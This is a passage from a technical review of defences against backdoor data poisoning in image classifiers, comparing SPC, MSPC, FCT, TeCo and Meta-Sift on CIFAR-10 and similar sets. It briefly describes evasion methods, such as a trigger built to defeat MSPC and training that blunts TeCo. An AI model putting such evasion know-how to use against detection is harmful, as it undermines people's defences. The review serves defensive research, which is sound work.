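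Pal and colleagues examined the poisoned samples with low SPC and found that brightening had often erased the trigger. Their Blend attack mixes 80% of the original image with 20% of a random pattern, so the pattern can add at most 0.2 to any pixel. Once clipping has turned a region white, the pattern is no longer visible there. In their example, the trigger had practically vanished at a multiplier of 7.

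Multiplying pixel values can also hide a visible patch. Hou, Feng and colleagues point out that a plain white square disappears when its surroundings turn white. The pattern on the truck stays visible because it contains black pixels, which multiplication can't change.

Clean images with high SPC often showed dark objects. A pixel of 0.05 only reaches 0.6 at a multiplier of 12, so a dark shape can stay recognisable while everything around it turns white. Pal and colleagues also found images that became entirely white but kept their label, because the network happened to give a blank image the same label. In one picture of a cat, only a yellow patch remained visible after brightening, and the network still predicted "cat". It also predicted "cat" when they pasted the patch onto a black background, so it had apparently learned to associate the patch with cats.

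### How MSPC repairs the score

Pal and colleagues wanted a method that needs no clean images and no hand-picked threshold. Their answer, mask-aware SPC (MSPC), tries to find the part of the image where the trigger has its effect and brightens only that part. It works as follows:

1. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the whole suspect set, without augmentation.
2. The defender creates a mask, a grid of weights between 0 and 1 that applies to every image in the set. All the weights start at 1, so at first the mask hides nothing.
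3. For each image, the defender subtracts 0.1 from every pixel, multiplies the result by the mask and makes eleven brightened copies.
4. Each copy that keeps the label of the original image counts as +1, and each copy that loses it counts as −1. The MSPC score is the average, and images with a score above zero become the suspects.
5. The defender adjusts the mask so that the suspects keep their predictions while as little of the image as possible remains visible.
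6. The defender repeats steps 3 to 5 with the new mask. Pal and colleagues used four rounds on CIFAR-10.

The subtraction in step 3 delays clipping. A pixel of 0.2 turns white at a multiplier of 5, but after the subtraction it is 0.1 and doesn't turn white until 10. A faint trigger can therefore survive in more copies.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the two-level optimisation. The upper level chooses the suspects for a given mask, and the lower level chooses the mask m for a given set of suspects by minimising

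(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/|S|) Σₙ KL(F(xᵢ) ‖ F(n·xᵢᵐ)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here N is the number of training samples, and wᵢ is 1 for a suspect and 0 for any other image, so only suspects influence the mask. F gives the network's output probabilities, and xᵢᵐ is the image after the subtraction and masking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last term, the sum of the mask's weights, penalises a large mask. The formula uses probabilities because a count of matching labels changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for gradient descent.

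MSPC's automatic threshold is the same rule as a threshold of 0.5 on ordinary SPC, because an MSPC score above zero means that more than half the copies kept their label. Ties are impossible because eleven is an odd number of copies. The rule works better in MSPC because the mask and the subtraction move poisoned samples above the halfway point and clean ones below it.

Somewhat surprisingly, the procedure recovers from a bad start. For Blend, the rates for ordinary SPC imply about 640 poisoned suspects and more than 8,000 clean ones. The first round of MSPC also subtracts 0.1, so its suspects will differ somewhat, but they could easily be mostly clean too. The procedure may recover because the poisoned images all contain the same pattern in the same place, so one mask can preserve all their predictions. The clean images have little in common, so no small mask would work for many of them.

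### What MSPC finds, attack by attack

The next table gives Pal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last two columns use MSPC's built-in threshold.

| Attack | SPC AUROC | STRIP AUROC | MSPC AUROC | MSPC true positives | MSPC false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 100% | 15.6% |
| Blend | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 99.9% | 10.4% |
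| CL | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 99.6% | 14.3% |
| TUAP | 0.813 | 0.986 | 0.928 | 99.0% | 15.1% |
| Trojan | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 100% | 10.2% |
| WaNet | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.933 | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| DFST | 0.352 | 0.768 | 0.575 | – | – |
| Adap-Blend | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.905 | 90.4% | 12.0% |

The poisoning rate is 0.3% for Adap-Blend and 10% for the other attacks. Pal and colleagues define it as a share of the whole training set. By that definition, the two clean-label attacks, CL and TUAP, would have poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. Pal and colleagues may have counted differently for these attacks, so the CL and TUAP rows are hard to compare with the rest.

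MSPC beats ordinary SPC on every attack, by an especially large margin on Blend. STRIP has a higher AUROC than MSPC on six of the eight attacks, but it uses 100 clean images that MSPC doesn't need. MSPC has the higher average AUROC, 0.894 against 0.846, only because STRIP does so badly on Adap-Blend. Without that attack, STRIP would average 0.947 and MSPC 0.893.

Pal and colleagues reported 0.896 for STRIP on WaNet, which is also far above the 0.475 that Guo and colleagues reported. The two groups tested different images, and Pal and colleagues used a version of WaNet that doesn't interfere with training and may be easier to detect.

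MSPC flags many clean samples on CIFAR-10. Under BadNets, it finds all 5,000 poisoned samples but also flags about 7,000 clean ones, for a poison precision of 42%. Under Adap-Blend, there are only about 150 poisoned samples, and MSPC flags nearly 6,000 clean ones, so the poison precision is around 2%. On Tiny ImageNet and a subset of ImageNet, each with 200 classes, the false positive rate was never above 0.6%.

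Missed poisoned samples can matter more. Under Blend on the ImageNet subset, MSPC found 93.5% of the poisoned samples, but a new model trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 89%. The true positive rate for WaNet also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. When Pal and colleagues halved the poisoning rate, the average true positive rate rose to 99.9% for WaNet but fell to 83.1% for Blend.

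MSPC fails most clearly on DFST, an attack that repaints the whole image in the style of a sunrise. Its AUROC against this attack is 0.575, barely better than chance. A single mask may have nothing to isolate because the style has no specific location in the image, though Pal and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

Pal and colleagues also designed a trigger to defeat MSPC. They assumed the attacker had a finished mask, and searched for a pattern that would stop working when the image was brightened through that mask. On the model used for the search, the average score of triggered images fell from 0.99 to −0.72, and the attack still succeeded every time. But when they poisoned a fresh training set with this trigger and trained a new model, MSPC detected the poisoned images with an average AUROC of 0.955. They suggest that the new model may lead to a different mask, or that the trigger's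 resistance may not transfer between models. An attacker who can only poison data has to choose the trigger before the defender trains a model, which makes this evasion harder.

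## When a transformation breaks the trigger and when it leaves it intact

Rotation moves the features of poisoned samples further than those of clean samples, which makes poisoned samples look fragile. But they look robust under brightening, where they usually keep their predicted labels more often than clean samples do. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite the first result in their review of earlier defences, then build their own defence on the opposite premise without explaining how both can hold.

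The likely explanation is that rotation breaks most triggers and brightening leaves many intact. When the trigger breaks, a poisoned sample's features move back towards its true class, as in Chen, Wu and Wang's argument for FCT, while a clean sample has no trigger to lose. If the trigger survives, it keeps the poisoned sample's prediction from changing, while clean samples' predictions drift because the transformation damages the object.

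This is an inference from several studies, none of which set out to test it. If it is right, a single backdoored network should show both directions, depending on whether the defender damages the trigger or the objects.

### One network, both directions

Li and colleagues come closest to that test. Besides shifting their trigger by a few pixels, they kept it in place and changed its brightness. The trigger was a small square of black (0) and grey (128) pixels, on a scale where white is 255. Darkening the grey pixels cut the ASR sharply, but lightening them, even to pure white, made no difference.

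Contrast is a plausible reason, since lighter grey stands out more against black and darker grey blends into it. Li and colleagues don't claim to know the reason, and say the effect of a trigger's appearance needs more study. They changed only the trigger here, whereas a defender who brightens an image changes the rest of the image too.

Their tests on whole images are closer to what a defender does. The table gives the results, as percentages, for ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10. The BadNets attack poisoned 25% of the whole training set, and the label-consistent attack poisoned 25% of the target class.

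| Change to the test images | BadNets ACC | BadNets ASR | Label-consistent ACC | Label-consistent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 100 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Flip left to right | 93.6 | 0.8 | 92.3 | 98.8 |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 91.4 | 1.5 | 89.9 | 4.8 |
| Random noise (standard deviation 20 out of 255) | 36.4 | 100 | 44.6 | 99.6 |
| Random brightness change (up to 40%) | 93.4 | 100 | 91.9 | 92.6 |

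After shrinking, nearly all the images with the BadNets trigger lose the target label, while accuracy on clean images drops by less than 3 percentage points. After adding noise, every triggered image keeps the target label, but more than half of the clean images go from a correct prediction to a wrong one. A defender who flagged images with unstable predictions would therefore catch the triggered images after shrinking, but would mistakenly flag clean images after adding noise.

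Some transformations barely change the model's predictions on either poisoned or clean samples. The label-consistent attack's symmetrical trigger survives a flip, and so do the clean predictions, so flipping barely helps the defender tell the two groups apart. The brightness changes were too mild to affect either group much. Even the largest setting multiplies pixel values by a random factor between only 0.6 and 1.4, while SPC uses factors of 3 and above.

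The strength of a transformation also matters, and the same small change can break a trigger more often in one network than in another. When Li and colleagues shrank the images by only 2 pixels, the label-consistent attack still succeeded on 24.2% of triggered images with ResNet-34 and on 67.1% with VGG-19.

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter version of the study, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets trigger stopped working. They describe only a few pictures and give no success rate, but the failure makes sense because moving a camera shifts and rescales the trigger much as shrinking does.

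### How far the features move and whether the label changes

FCT also differs from SPC in that it measures how far features move rather than whether the predicted label changes, and the two can disagree. Suppose the earlier toy network, which places trucks around (0, 10) and birds around (9, 1), predicts "bird" whenever the first coordinate is larger. A truck whose features move from (0, 10) to (4, 8) has an FCT of 20 and keeps its label. An ambiguous truck whose features move from (5, 5.5) to (5.5, 5) has an FCT of 0.5, but its label changes to "bird".

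It would be natural to suspect that this difference in measurement explains the two directions. But the direction follows the transformation, whichever kind of quantity the researchers measured:

| Transformation | Quantity measured | Which images change more? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | Distance between features (FCT) | Poisoned | Chen, Wu and Wang |
| Shrinking and padding | Predicted label | Triggered | Li and colleagues |
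| Strong brightening | Predicted label (SPC) | Clean, for most triggers | Guo and colleagues |
| A patch in a random place | Distance between output probabilities | Clean | Pu and colleagues |

The kind of quantity measured doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two halves of the table. Each half includes both kinds, and the two rows about labels disagree with each other. The comparison is imperfect because the four groups used different networks and the middle two rows come from test images.

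What the defender measures matters more for clean-label attacks. If rotation breaks the trigger on a poisoned image of a bird, the network still predicts "bird" because the image shows one, so a defender who checked only the label would see no change. FCT can at least detect a small change in the image's features, which fine-tuning with the intra-class loss enlarges. Brightening avoids the problem when the trigger survives it, because the test then depends on clean bird images losing their label while poisoned ones keep theirs. This may be why SPC detects the CL attack reasonably well without such fine-tuning.

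Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, connect the two kinds of quantity with a theorem. They study defences that alter an image before the network sees it, and prove that

E‖F(x) − F(τ(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ′)

The left side is the average change in the output probabilities F when the defender applies the transformation τ. K is the number of classes, and α is a ratio of probability densities that depends on the images and the transformation. μ and μ′ are the distributions of the features before and after the transformation. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to form the other.

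According to the bound, predictions can't change much on average unless the features move, so a group of samples with very low FCT should have stable predictions. But features can move a long way while the predictions stay the same, so a high FCT doesn't guarantee a change of label. The theorem also doesn't determine which group moves further under a given transformation. It applies to the features that enter the final softmax function, one layer later than the f(x) in FCT, so it holds for FCT only up to a constant factor.

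### Thirty-six pairs of transformations

Chen, Wu and Wang tested how much FCT depends on the choice of transformation. They applied six transformations (rotation, translation, a left-to-right flip, a random crop, Gaussian blur, and erasing a random rectangle) two at a time, in all 36 ordered combinations, to training sets poisoned by BadNets, Blend and SIG. For each pair, they computed clean precision among the samples with the lowest FCT and poison precision among those with the highest.

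For BadNets and Blend, most pairs gave 100% on both measures, but clean precision was rounded, so around five poisoned samples could remain among the supposedly clean ones.

Flipping twice was the clearest failure. The second flip undoes the first, so the network receives the same image both times and every sample has an FCT of zero. Poison precision was extremely low, as expected if FCT works by disturbing the trigger. But this is weak evidence for that explanation, because any score of this kind would fail with a transformation that changes nothing.

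Erasing is more informative because it does change the image. Pairs that ended with erasing did slightly worse, and Chen, Wu and Wang suggest that the erased rectangle may miss the trigger. Their explanation fits a small patch, because a 10-by-10 rectangle can occupy 529 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and only 9 of those touch a 3-by-3 patch in the corner. A faint overlay covers the whole image, so the rectangle would always remove some of it but leave most of it intact.

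The suggestion doesn't explain why erasing would do harm after a rotation, which would already have moved the trigger. Perhaps the erased rectangle sometimes removes part of the object in clean images and raises their scores too.

The SIG results are harder to interpret. Clean precision was high and poison precision was low, but the defender flagged 2,500 samples as poisoned when only 500 in the set were, so even a perfect ranking would have had a poison precision of 20%.

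The six transformations did not include brightening. The experiment therefore shows that FCT works with many transformations that move or obscure a trigger, but not what happens to FCT when the trigger survives.

### Stronger transformations also move clean samples

Chen, Shao and colleagues show that using the strongest transformation available to damage the trigger has a drawback. They tested a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with two transformations whose strength they could vary. One shrinks the image and pads the edges, and the other hides part of the image and has a trained network fill in the gap.

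As they increased the strength, the features moved further from their original positions and the ASR fell. Accuracy on clean images also fell, and the centre of the clean samples shifted in the t-SNE plots. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid, because a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like has to disturb everything in the image.

For FCT, this means that a stronger transformation raises the scores of clean samples as well as poisoned ones. Once the trigger has stopped working, strengthening the transformation can only distort the objects further. The best transformation would be just strong enough to disable the trigger.

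A flip comes close to this ideal for BadNets, since it removes almost the whole attack and lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. But it fails on symmetrical triggers, and a defender can't know in advance whether the trigger is symmetrical. Random rotation alters the objects more, but its effect depends less on the trigger's shape. Chen, Shao and colleagues didn't compute FCT for individual samples, so a defender can't use their results to determine which strength separates the two groups best.

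### Perturbations that miss the trigger

Pu and colleagues tested an alteration that strongly affects clean images but usually misses the trigger. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, once with BadNets and once with Blend, until the attack success rate was at least 99%. They then pasted a patch into a random part of each training image. The patch contained an adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed from the network's gradients to worsen its prediction. For each sample, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the output probabilities changed.

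Most poisoned samples changed little under both attacks, and clean samples tended to change more. Pu and colleagues' patch lands in a random place, like the rectangle in the erasing experiment, so it usually misses a small trigger and leaves most of an overlay intact. The patch's contents are designed to change the network's prediction, and a clean sample has no trigger to counteract them. Pu and colleagues conclude that poisoned samples are more robust to perturbation, which is too general given what rotation and shrinking do to the same two attacks.

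The two groups' scores overlapped, so Pu and colleagues don't use the score to pick out poisoned samples directly. They take only a small number of samples with the largest changes and treat them as clean. A defender who followed the FCT rule, which treats the largest changes as suspicious, would wrongly suspect these samples.

They also adapt the kernel-regression argument behind SPC into a theorem. Like that argument, it requires about as many poisoned samples as clean ones, but only about one sample in twenty was poisoned in their experiment. The theorem also allows for a general perturbation and does little to specify which perturbations would damage the trigger. If it covered every perturbation, it would cover a 3-pixel shift of the trigger, which was enough to make most BadNets attacks fail in Li and colleagues' experiment.

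### Detection without choosing a direction

If a trigger survives some alterations and breaks under others, a defender can look for that unevenness instead of guessing whether the trigger will survive or break. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called TeCo, which uses a standard set of 15 image corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

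Liu and colleagues first applied the corruptions to networks with five different backdoors. As the severity rose, accuracy on clean images fell at a similar pace for most corruption types, but the ASR stayed high under some and collapsed under others.

To score an image, the defender applies each of the 15 corruptions at five increasing levels of severity and records the first level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never changes. The TeCo score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger.

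Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean image loses its label at level 3 under eight corruptions and at level 2 under the other seven. Its score is 0.5. A triggered image that keeps its label at every level of eight corruptions (recorded as 6) and loses it at level 1 under the other seven has a score of 2.5. The score would barely change if the two groups of corruptions swapped effects, so the defender doesn't need to know which corruptions break the trigger.

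With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.918 for detecting triggered test images across seven attacks, and it never fell below 0.868 on a ResNet-type network. STRIP averaged 0.584. On Input-aware, an attack that makes a different trigger for each image, STRIP scored 0.283 and TeCo scored 0.905. Overlaying other images in that attack usually left predictions less certain for triggered images than for clean ones, the reverse of what STRIP relies on.

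TeCo's performance varies. On BadNets, its AUROC dropped from 0.911 to 0.682 when Liu and colleagues switched to a small vision transformer. Choosing a threshold without clean images also lowers performance, and a fixed threshold of 1 classified about 79% of images correctly on average.

Liu and colleagues divided the corruptions into four groups and found that one group wasn't enough for good detection, but that performance improved as they combined more. This fits the idea that the score needs some corruptions that break the trigger and some that don't. By the same reasoning, TeCo should miss a trigger that survives every corruption, because it would record a 6 for all 15 corruptions and the standard deviation would be zero.

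An attacker who controls training can weaken the signal. Liu and colleagues trained networks to respond to corruption the same way whether or not the trigger was present. For SSBA on CIFAR-10, this cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR stayed near 92%. The adapted BadNets attack lost much more of its ASR. On traffic signs and CIFAR-100, the adapted SSBA attack was still easy to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.91.

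Liu and colleagues designed TeCo to screen inputs to a deployed model and didn't test it on training sets. Scoring the CIFAR-10 training set would take up to 3.75 million corrupted copies, 15 times as many as SPC needs with five multipliers. Clean-label poison could be a bigger problem than the extra computation. None of the seven attacks was clean-label, and the model would tend to keep labeling a poisoned bird image "bird" even under corruptions that break its trigger. The image's recorded severity levels might then vary less across corruptions than those of a triggered truck.

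### Which direction to expect

The next table combines the evidence on individual attacks. The middle column shows how far features move, and the last shows how often predicted labels stay the same.

| Attack | Features under rotation and translation (FCT) | Predicted labels under strong brightening (SPC) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Trojan | Poisoned samples move further | Poisoned samples keep their labels more often |
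| Blend | Poisoned samples move further | Little or no reliable difference |
| CL | The groups overlap until fine-tuning, then poisoned samples move further | Poisoned samples keep their labels more often |
| SSBA / ISSBA | Poisoned samples probably move further, since repair based on FCT works | Triggered images keep their labels more often |
| WaNet | No scores in these studies | Poisoned samples keep their labels more often, by a margin that varies widely |
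| Adap-Blend, DFST | No scores in these studies | Poisoned samples keep their labels less often |

The last column depends heavily on whether brightening washes out the trigger. In Pal and colleagues' tests, SPC performed far below chance on Adap-Blend and DFST, so a defender who discarded the high-scoring samples would mostly discard clean ones.

The direction in the middle column is more consistent, at least among the attacks that Chen, Wu and Wang tested. Most of those triggers depend on their position or orientation, which rotation and translation will change. A defender who knows nothing about the trigger therefore has better reason to suspect a sample with a high FCT under rotation than one with a high SPC.

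Some triggers tolerate spatial changes, and others, such as those in *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), are themselves a rotation or translation. Against either kind, a defender can't assume that a spatial transformation will disable the trigger and leave clean samples alone, so the FCT scores of poisoned and clean samples would probably overlap more. *BATT* does not test FCT or SPC, however.

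The most direct test of this explanation would be to train one network on a poisoned set and compute both FCT and label consistency under both rotation and brightening. None of these studies does that. If the explanation is right, poisoned samples should have a lower FCT than clean ones when a BadNets trigger survives brightening, and rotating them should make their predicted labels less stable. Li and colleagues' results on shrinking support the second prediction well. The first is still a guess, because a trigger can keep the predicted label the same even when the underlying features change a lot.

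## From a score to a filtered training set

A score like FCT ranks training samples by how suspicious they are. To filter the set, a defender must also decide how many to remove, and even a perfect ranking doesn't determine that number. When Pal and colleagues tested FCT on CIFAR-10 against the BadNets attack, its AUROC was 1.000, so practically every poisoned sample scored higher than every clean one. They had poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images. A defender who removed the top-scoring 5% would catch 2,500 of them and leave the other 2,500 in.

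### The FCT split

Chen and colleagues treat the 20% of samples with the lowest FCT scores as clean, the 5% with the highest scores as poisoned, and the remaining 75% as uncertain. They use these proportions for every attack in their main experiments.

On CIFAR-10, this sorts 10,000 samples as clean and 2,500 as poisoned, and leaves 37,500 uncertain. Poisoning 10% of the samples in the eligible classes gives 4,500 poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack and 500 in a clean-label one. The table shows where these would end up if FCT ranked them all above every clean sample.

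| Subset | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted as clean (10,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (37,500) | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorted as poisoned (2,500) | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Best possible poison precision | 100% | 20% | 0% |

In the dirty-label case, the filter misses at least 2,000 poisoned samples. If the defender deletes the flagged samples and trains on the rest, at least 4.2% of the new training set is poisoned. Chen and colleagues also ran BadNets with 2,250 poisoned samples (4.5% of the whole set), and its ASR was 99.98%, so the new model would almost certainly have the backdoor too.

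Deletion could work in the clean-label case only if the ranking is nearly perfect, and it would also remove 2,000 good images. Missing one poisoned sample in twenty would leave 25, enough for *Narcissus* to work.

Flagging more samples can reduce the retrained model's accuracy. Pal and colleagues deleted everything that MSPC's built-in threshold had flagged under BadNets on CIFAR-10, including about 7,000 clean images, and retrained. The ASR fell to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. They say they don't advocate retraining and that defenders can use the flagged samples in other ways.

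Chen and colleagues use the samples sorted as poisoned to make a model unlearn the trigger, so they don't rely on deletion either. For unlearning, having good examples of the trigger matters more than finding every poisoned sample.

### What a precision of 9% means

Poison precision is hard to interpret without the baseline of random selection, which would achieve 1% in the clean-label case and 9% in the dirty-label case.

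This matters for the results on different network architectures. Chen and colleagues applied the same split to CIFAR-10 under BadNets with four networks:

| Network | Entries in f(x) | Clean precision | Poison precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 100% | 9.00% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8,832 | 99.93% | 21.09% |

Of the last two poison precisions, which they describe as relatively low, ResNet-50's 9.00% is exactly chance. A defender who picked 2,500 images at random would expect to find just as many poisoned ones, about 225. DenseNet-161's precision is a little more than twice chance.

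The low end of the ranking was much more reliable. A random 10,000 samples would include about 900 poisoned ones, but the 10,000 with the lowest scores included only about 7 on DenseNet-161 and too few to show after rounding on ResNet-50. That leaves roughly 4,275 poisoned samples in ResNet-50's uncertain subset, or 11.4% of it, so the uncertain samples were slightly more likely to be poisoned than those sorted as poisoned. The poisoned samples' features moved enough to keep them out of the bottom fifth, but many clean samples' features must have moved at least as far.

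Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap between clean and poisoned scores shrinks as the feature representation gets longer, because Euclidean distance may work poorly in high-dimensional spaces. The two networks with 512 entries did do best, but DenseNet-161 had higher precision than ResNet-50 despite having more than four times as many entries, so length can't be the only factor.

The networks also differ in depth and design. All four used the same settings, and the larger ones may have needed more than 2 epochs of training before scoring. Training them for longer, or compressing their features to 512 entries before measuring the distance, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does this, a defender has good reason to score the data with a ResNet-18 even if the final model will be larger.

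### Moving the two cut-offs

Chen and colleagues varied the two proportions one at a time on CIFAR-10, repaired the backdoored model with the resulting subsets, and measured clean accuracy (ACC) and attack success rate (ASR).

First they kept the share sorted as poisoned at 5% and raised the share sorted as clean from 0% to 80%. With no clean samples to learn from, the repaired model could have an extremely low ACC. ACC rose as the clean share grew, then levelled off. At 80% the ASR went up, probably because poisoned samples had entered the clean subset. They consider clean shares of 20% and 40% suitable.

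The rise at 80% also shows that the ranking is imperfect. Even a dirty-label set has 45,500 clean samples, so a perfect ranking would put only clean samples in the lowest 40,000 places. Some poisoned samples must have had middling scores.

They then kept the clean share at 20% and raised the share sorted as poisoned from 0% to 20%. At 0%, the model had nothing to unlearn, and the ASR could stay extremely high. The ASR fell as the share grew and then levelled off, but too large a share lowered ACC. A 20% share is 10,000 images, of which at least 5,500 are clean in a dirty-label attack and at least 9,500 in a clean-label one. The repair makes the model unlearn the correct labels of these clean images, so the lower ACC is unsurprising.

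A real defender can't tune the proportions this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. But the results level off, so a rough guess can still work.

Even at 20%, the five or so poisoned samples hidden by rounding make up 0.05% of the clean subset. Whether that matters depends on how the defender uses the subset.

### Picking clean samples is easier than finding all the poison

Many defences need a small set of images known to be clean, called a base set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how much poison such a set can contain before the defence stops working. Four of their tests involved backdoors:

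| Defence and its task | Poisoned samples in the base set | Result with a clean base set | Result with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned samples | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD: tell backdoored models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | ASR 12.6% | ASR 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | ASR 18.8% | ASR 62.7% |

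A single poisoned image made the frequency detector useless. By this standard, five poisoned images in 10,000 is quite good. A random draw of 100 images from such a subset would have about a 5% chance of including a poisoned one. A draw of 1,000 would include one at most half the time, and I-BAU failed with eight poisoned images.

The task is also easier than finding all the poison. A base set of 1,000 images uses about 2% of the clean samples in CIFAR-10, so the defender can skip any image that looks doubtful. To find all the poison, the defender must set the threshold low enough to catch the least suspicious poisoned sample, and every clean sample that scores above the threshold becomes a false alarm.

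Even so, Zeng and colleagues found that existing methods often did worse than random selection. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from the trained model and picks the training images closest to it. Under *Narcissus*, all 100 images it picked for the target class were poisoned, though only 10% of the images in that class were. Presumably the reconstructed image contained features of the trigger.

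Having people inspect the images doesn't solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 images, each with 10% manipulated. The inspectors missed about 11% of the samples from dirty-label backdoor attacks and more than 86% of those from attacks that left the labels correct, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data. It looks for a way to divide the training set so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other:

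1. It trains a classifier on the whole set for one epoch.
2. In a second pass, a small additional network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, based on the classifier's loss on it. The classifier learns mostly from samples with high weights, and the weighting network learns to give low weights to samples on which the classifier still does badly.
3. It repeats both passes with different random seeds, usually five times.
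4. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs every image, computes the weights again and averages them over the five runs.
5. It takes the samples with the highest average weights from each class.

Step 4 uses the same idea as FCT but applies it to a sample's weight instead of its features. The choice of transformation matters a lot. Under a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift could select 280 samples without including any poisoned ones when it used no transformation, 1,780 with a horizontal flip, and 4,990 with cropping and blurring. With a vertical flip it could select only 150, perhaps because clean images are also hard to classify upside down.

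Zeng and colleagues report that base sets of 1,000 samples contained no poisoned samples under any of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including label-flipping attacks without a trigger. The base sets stayed clean both when they poisoned about 40% of the affected classes and when they tried to disguise the poison by giving it a low loss on a model trained on clean data.

Meta-Sift becomes less precise as it selects a larger subset. Zeng and colleagues consider it reliable for about 5% of a dataset across different attacks, which is too little to train a good model on. When Pal and colleagues tried to extract 80–100% of the clean samples from a BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 set, poisoned samples began to get through. Chen and colleagues take 20%, which is more than the 5% considered reliable, so a few mistakes are likely.

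Meta-Sift also chooses the same number of samples from each class, whereas the FCT split ranks all classes together. If the features of some classes barely change under rotation, those classes could fill most of the clean subset and leave few examples of the others. A defender could avoid this by taking the lowest 20% within each class, though a heavily poisoned target class might then contribute more poisoned samples.

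### When the defender doesn't know how much poison there is

A defender rarely knows the poisoning rate, so a fixed 5% cut will usually be too large or too small. Chen and colleagues kept their filtering proportions fixed and tested poisoning rates of 5% and 20% of the samples in the eligible classes. For a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, these rates give 2,250 and 9,000 poisoned samples. The filter therefore flags at least 250 clean samples at the lower rate and misses at least 6,500 poisoned ones at the higher rate. The repair still reduced the average ASR over four attacks to 2.1% and 2.4%, so it tolerates a badly sized cut fairly well.

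High poisoning rates can be a bigger problem for Meta-Sift, which assumes that fewer than half the samples in each class are poisoned. If the "bird" class contains 9,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, 64% of it is poisoned. Zeng and colleagues found that Meta-Sift no longer produced a clean base set once the rate reached 50%.

At very low poisoning rates, the ranking may fail, and then no threshold will help. In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, about 150 images, with attacks designed to blend poisoned features into clean ones. They gave FCT the threshold with the largest gap between its true and false positive rates, which a defender couldn't find without knowing which samples were poisoned. Against Adap-Blend, FCT caught 85% of the poisoned samples but also flagged 81% of the clean ones, about 40,000 images. Unlearning the flagged samples cut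 accuracy from 93.7% to 22.5%.

A fixed 5% cut would at least have limited the damage to 2,500 images. The test also used an EfficientNetV2 network, and given the ResNet-50 result, the architecture may have caused some of the failure.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes a defense that divides the data into two pools and keeps updating the split during training, first by loss and then with a method inspired by meta-learning. Unlike cutting the ranking once, this gives the defender a chance to correct early mistakes.

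The training set may also contain no poison. A 5% cut would still flag 2,500 clean images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Since FCT has no natural unit, a defender can't recognize the mistake from the score values alone. They could plot the scores and look for a separate group at the high end, as BadNets produces, but finding none could also mean that FCT can't detect the attack.

Chen and colleagues report results only for attacks with an ASR above 85%, so they don't measure how much this false alarm would lower accuracy. Their ResNet-50 experiment is similar, because about 2,275 of the 2,500 flagged images were clean. Repairing that model lowered its accuracy from 90.9% to 88.5%. Running the defence on an unpoisoned model might lower its accuracy by about as much.

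Before filtering, the defender could test whether the trained model has a backdoor. MNTD does this but needs a clean base set. When Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to choose this set, MNTD's AUROC for BadNets on handwritten digits was 0.995, compared with 0.473 for a set drawn at random from the poisoned data. Meta-Sift can also be used when the training set is unpoisoned, because any subset it picks will be clean.

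## Training or repairing a model with the sorted samples

After sorting CIFAR-10 by FCT, a defender has 10,000 images that are probably clean, 2,500 that look poisoned and 37,500 in between. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to use the sorted images. D-ST (distinguishment and secure training) trains a new model from scratch, and D-BR (distinguishment and backdoor removal) repairs a model that already has the backdoor. Both treat the suspicious images as examples of what the model shouldn't learn.

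### How D-ST trains a new model

Training only on the 10,000 probably clean images would waste four fifths of the data. D-ST uses all the images but ignores most of their labels while it trains the feature extractor.

For images outside the clean subset, the defender uses contrastive learning, a way to learn features without labels. They make two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, and train the network to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. For one copy, the loss is

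ℓ = −log [ exp(a·b/T) / Σ exp(a·c/T) ]

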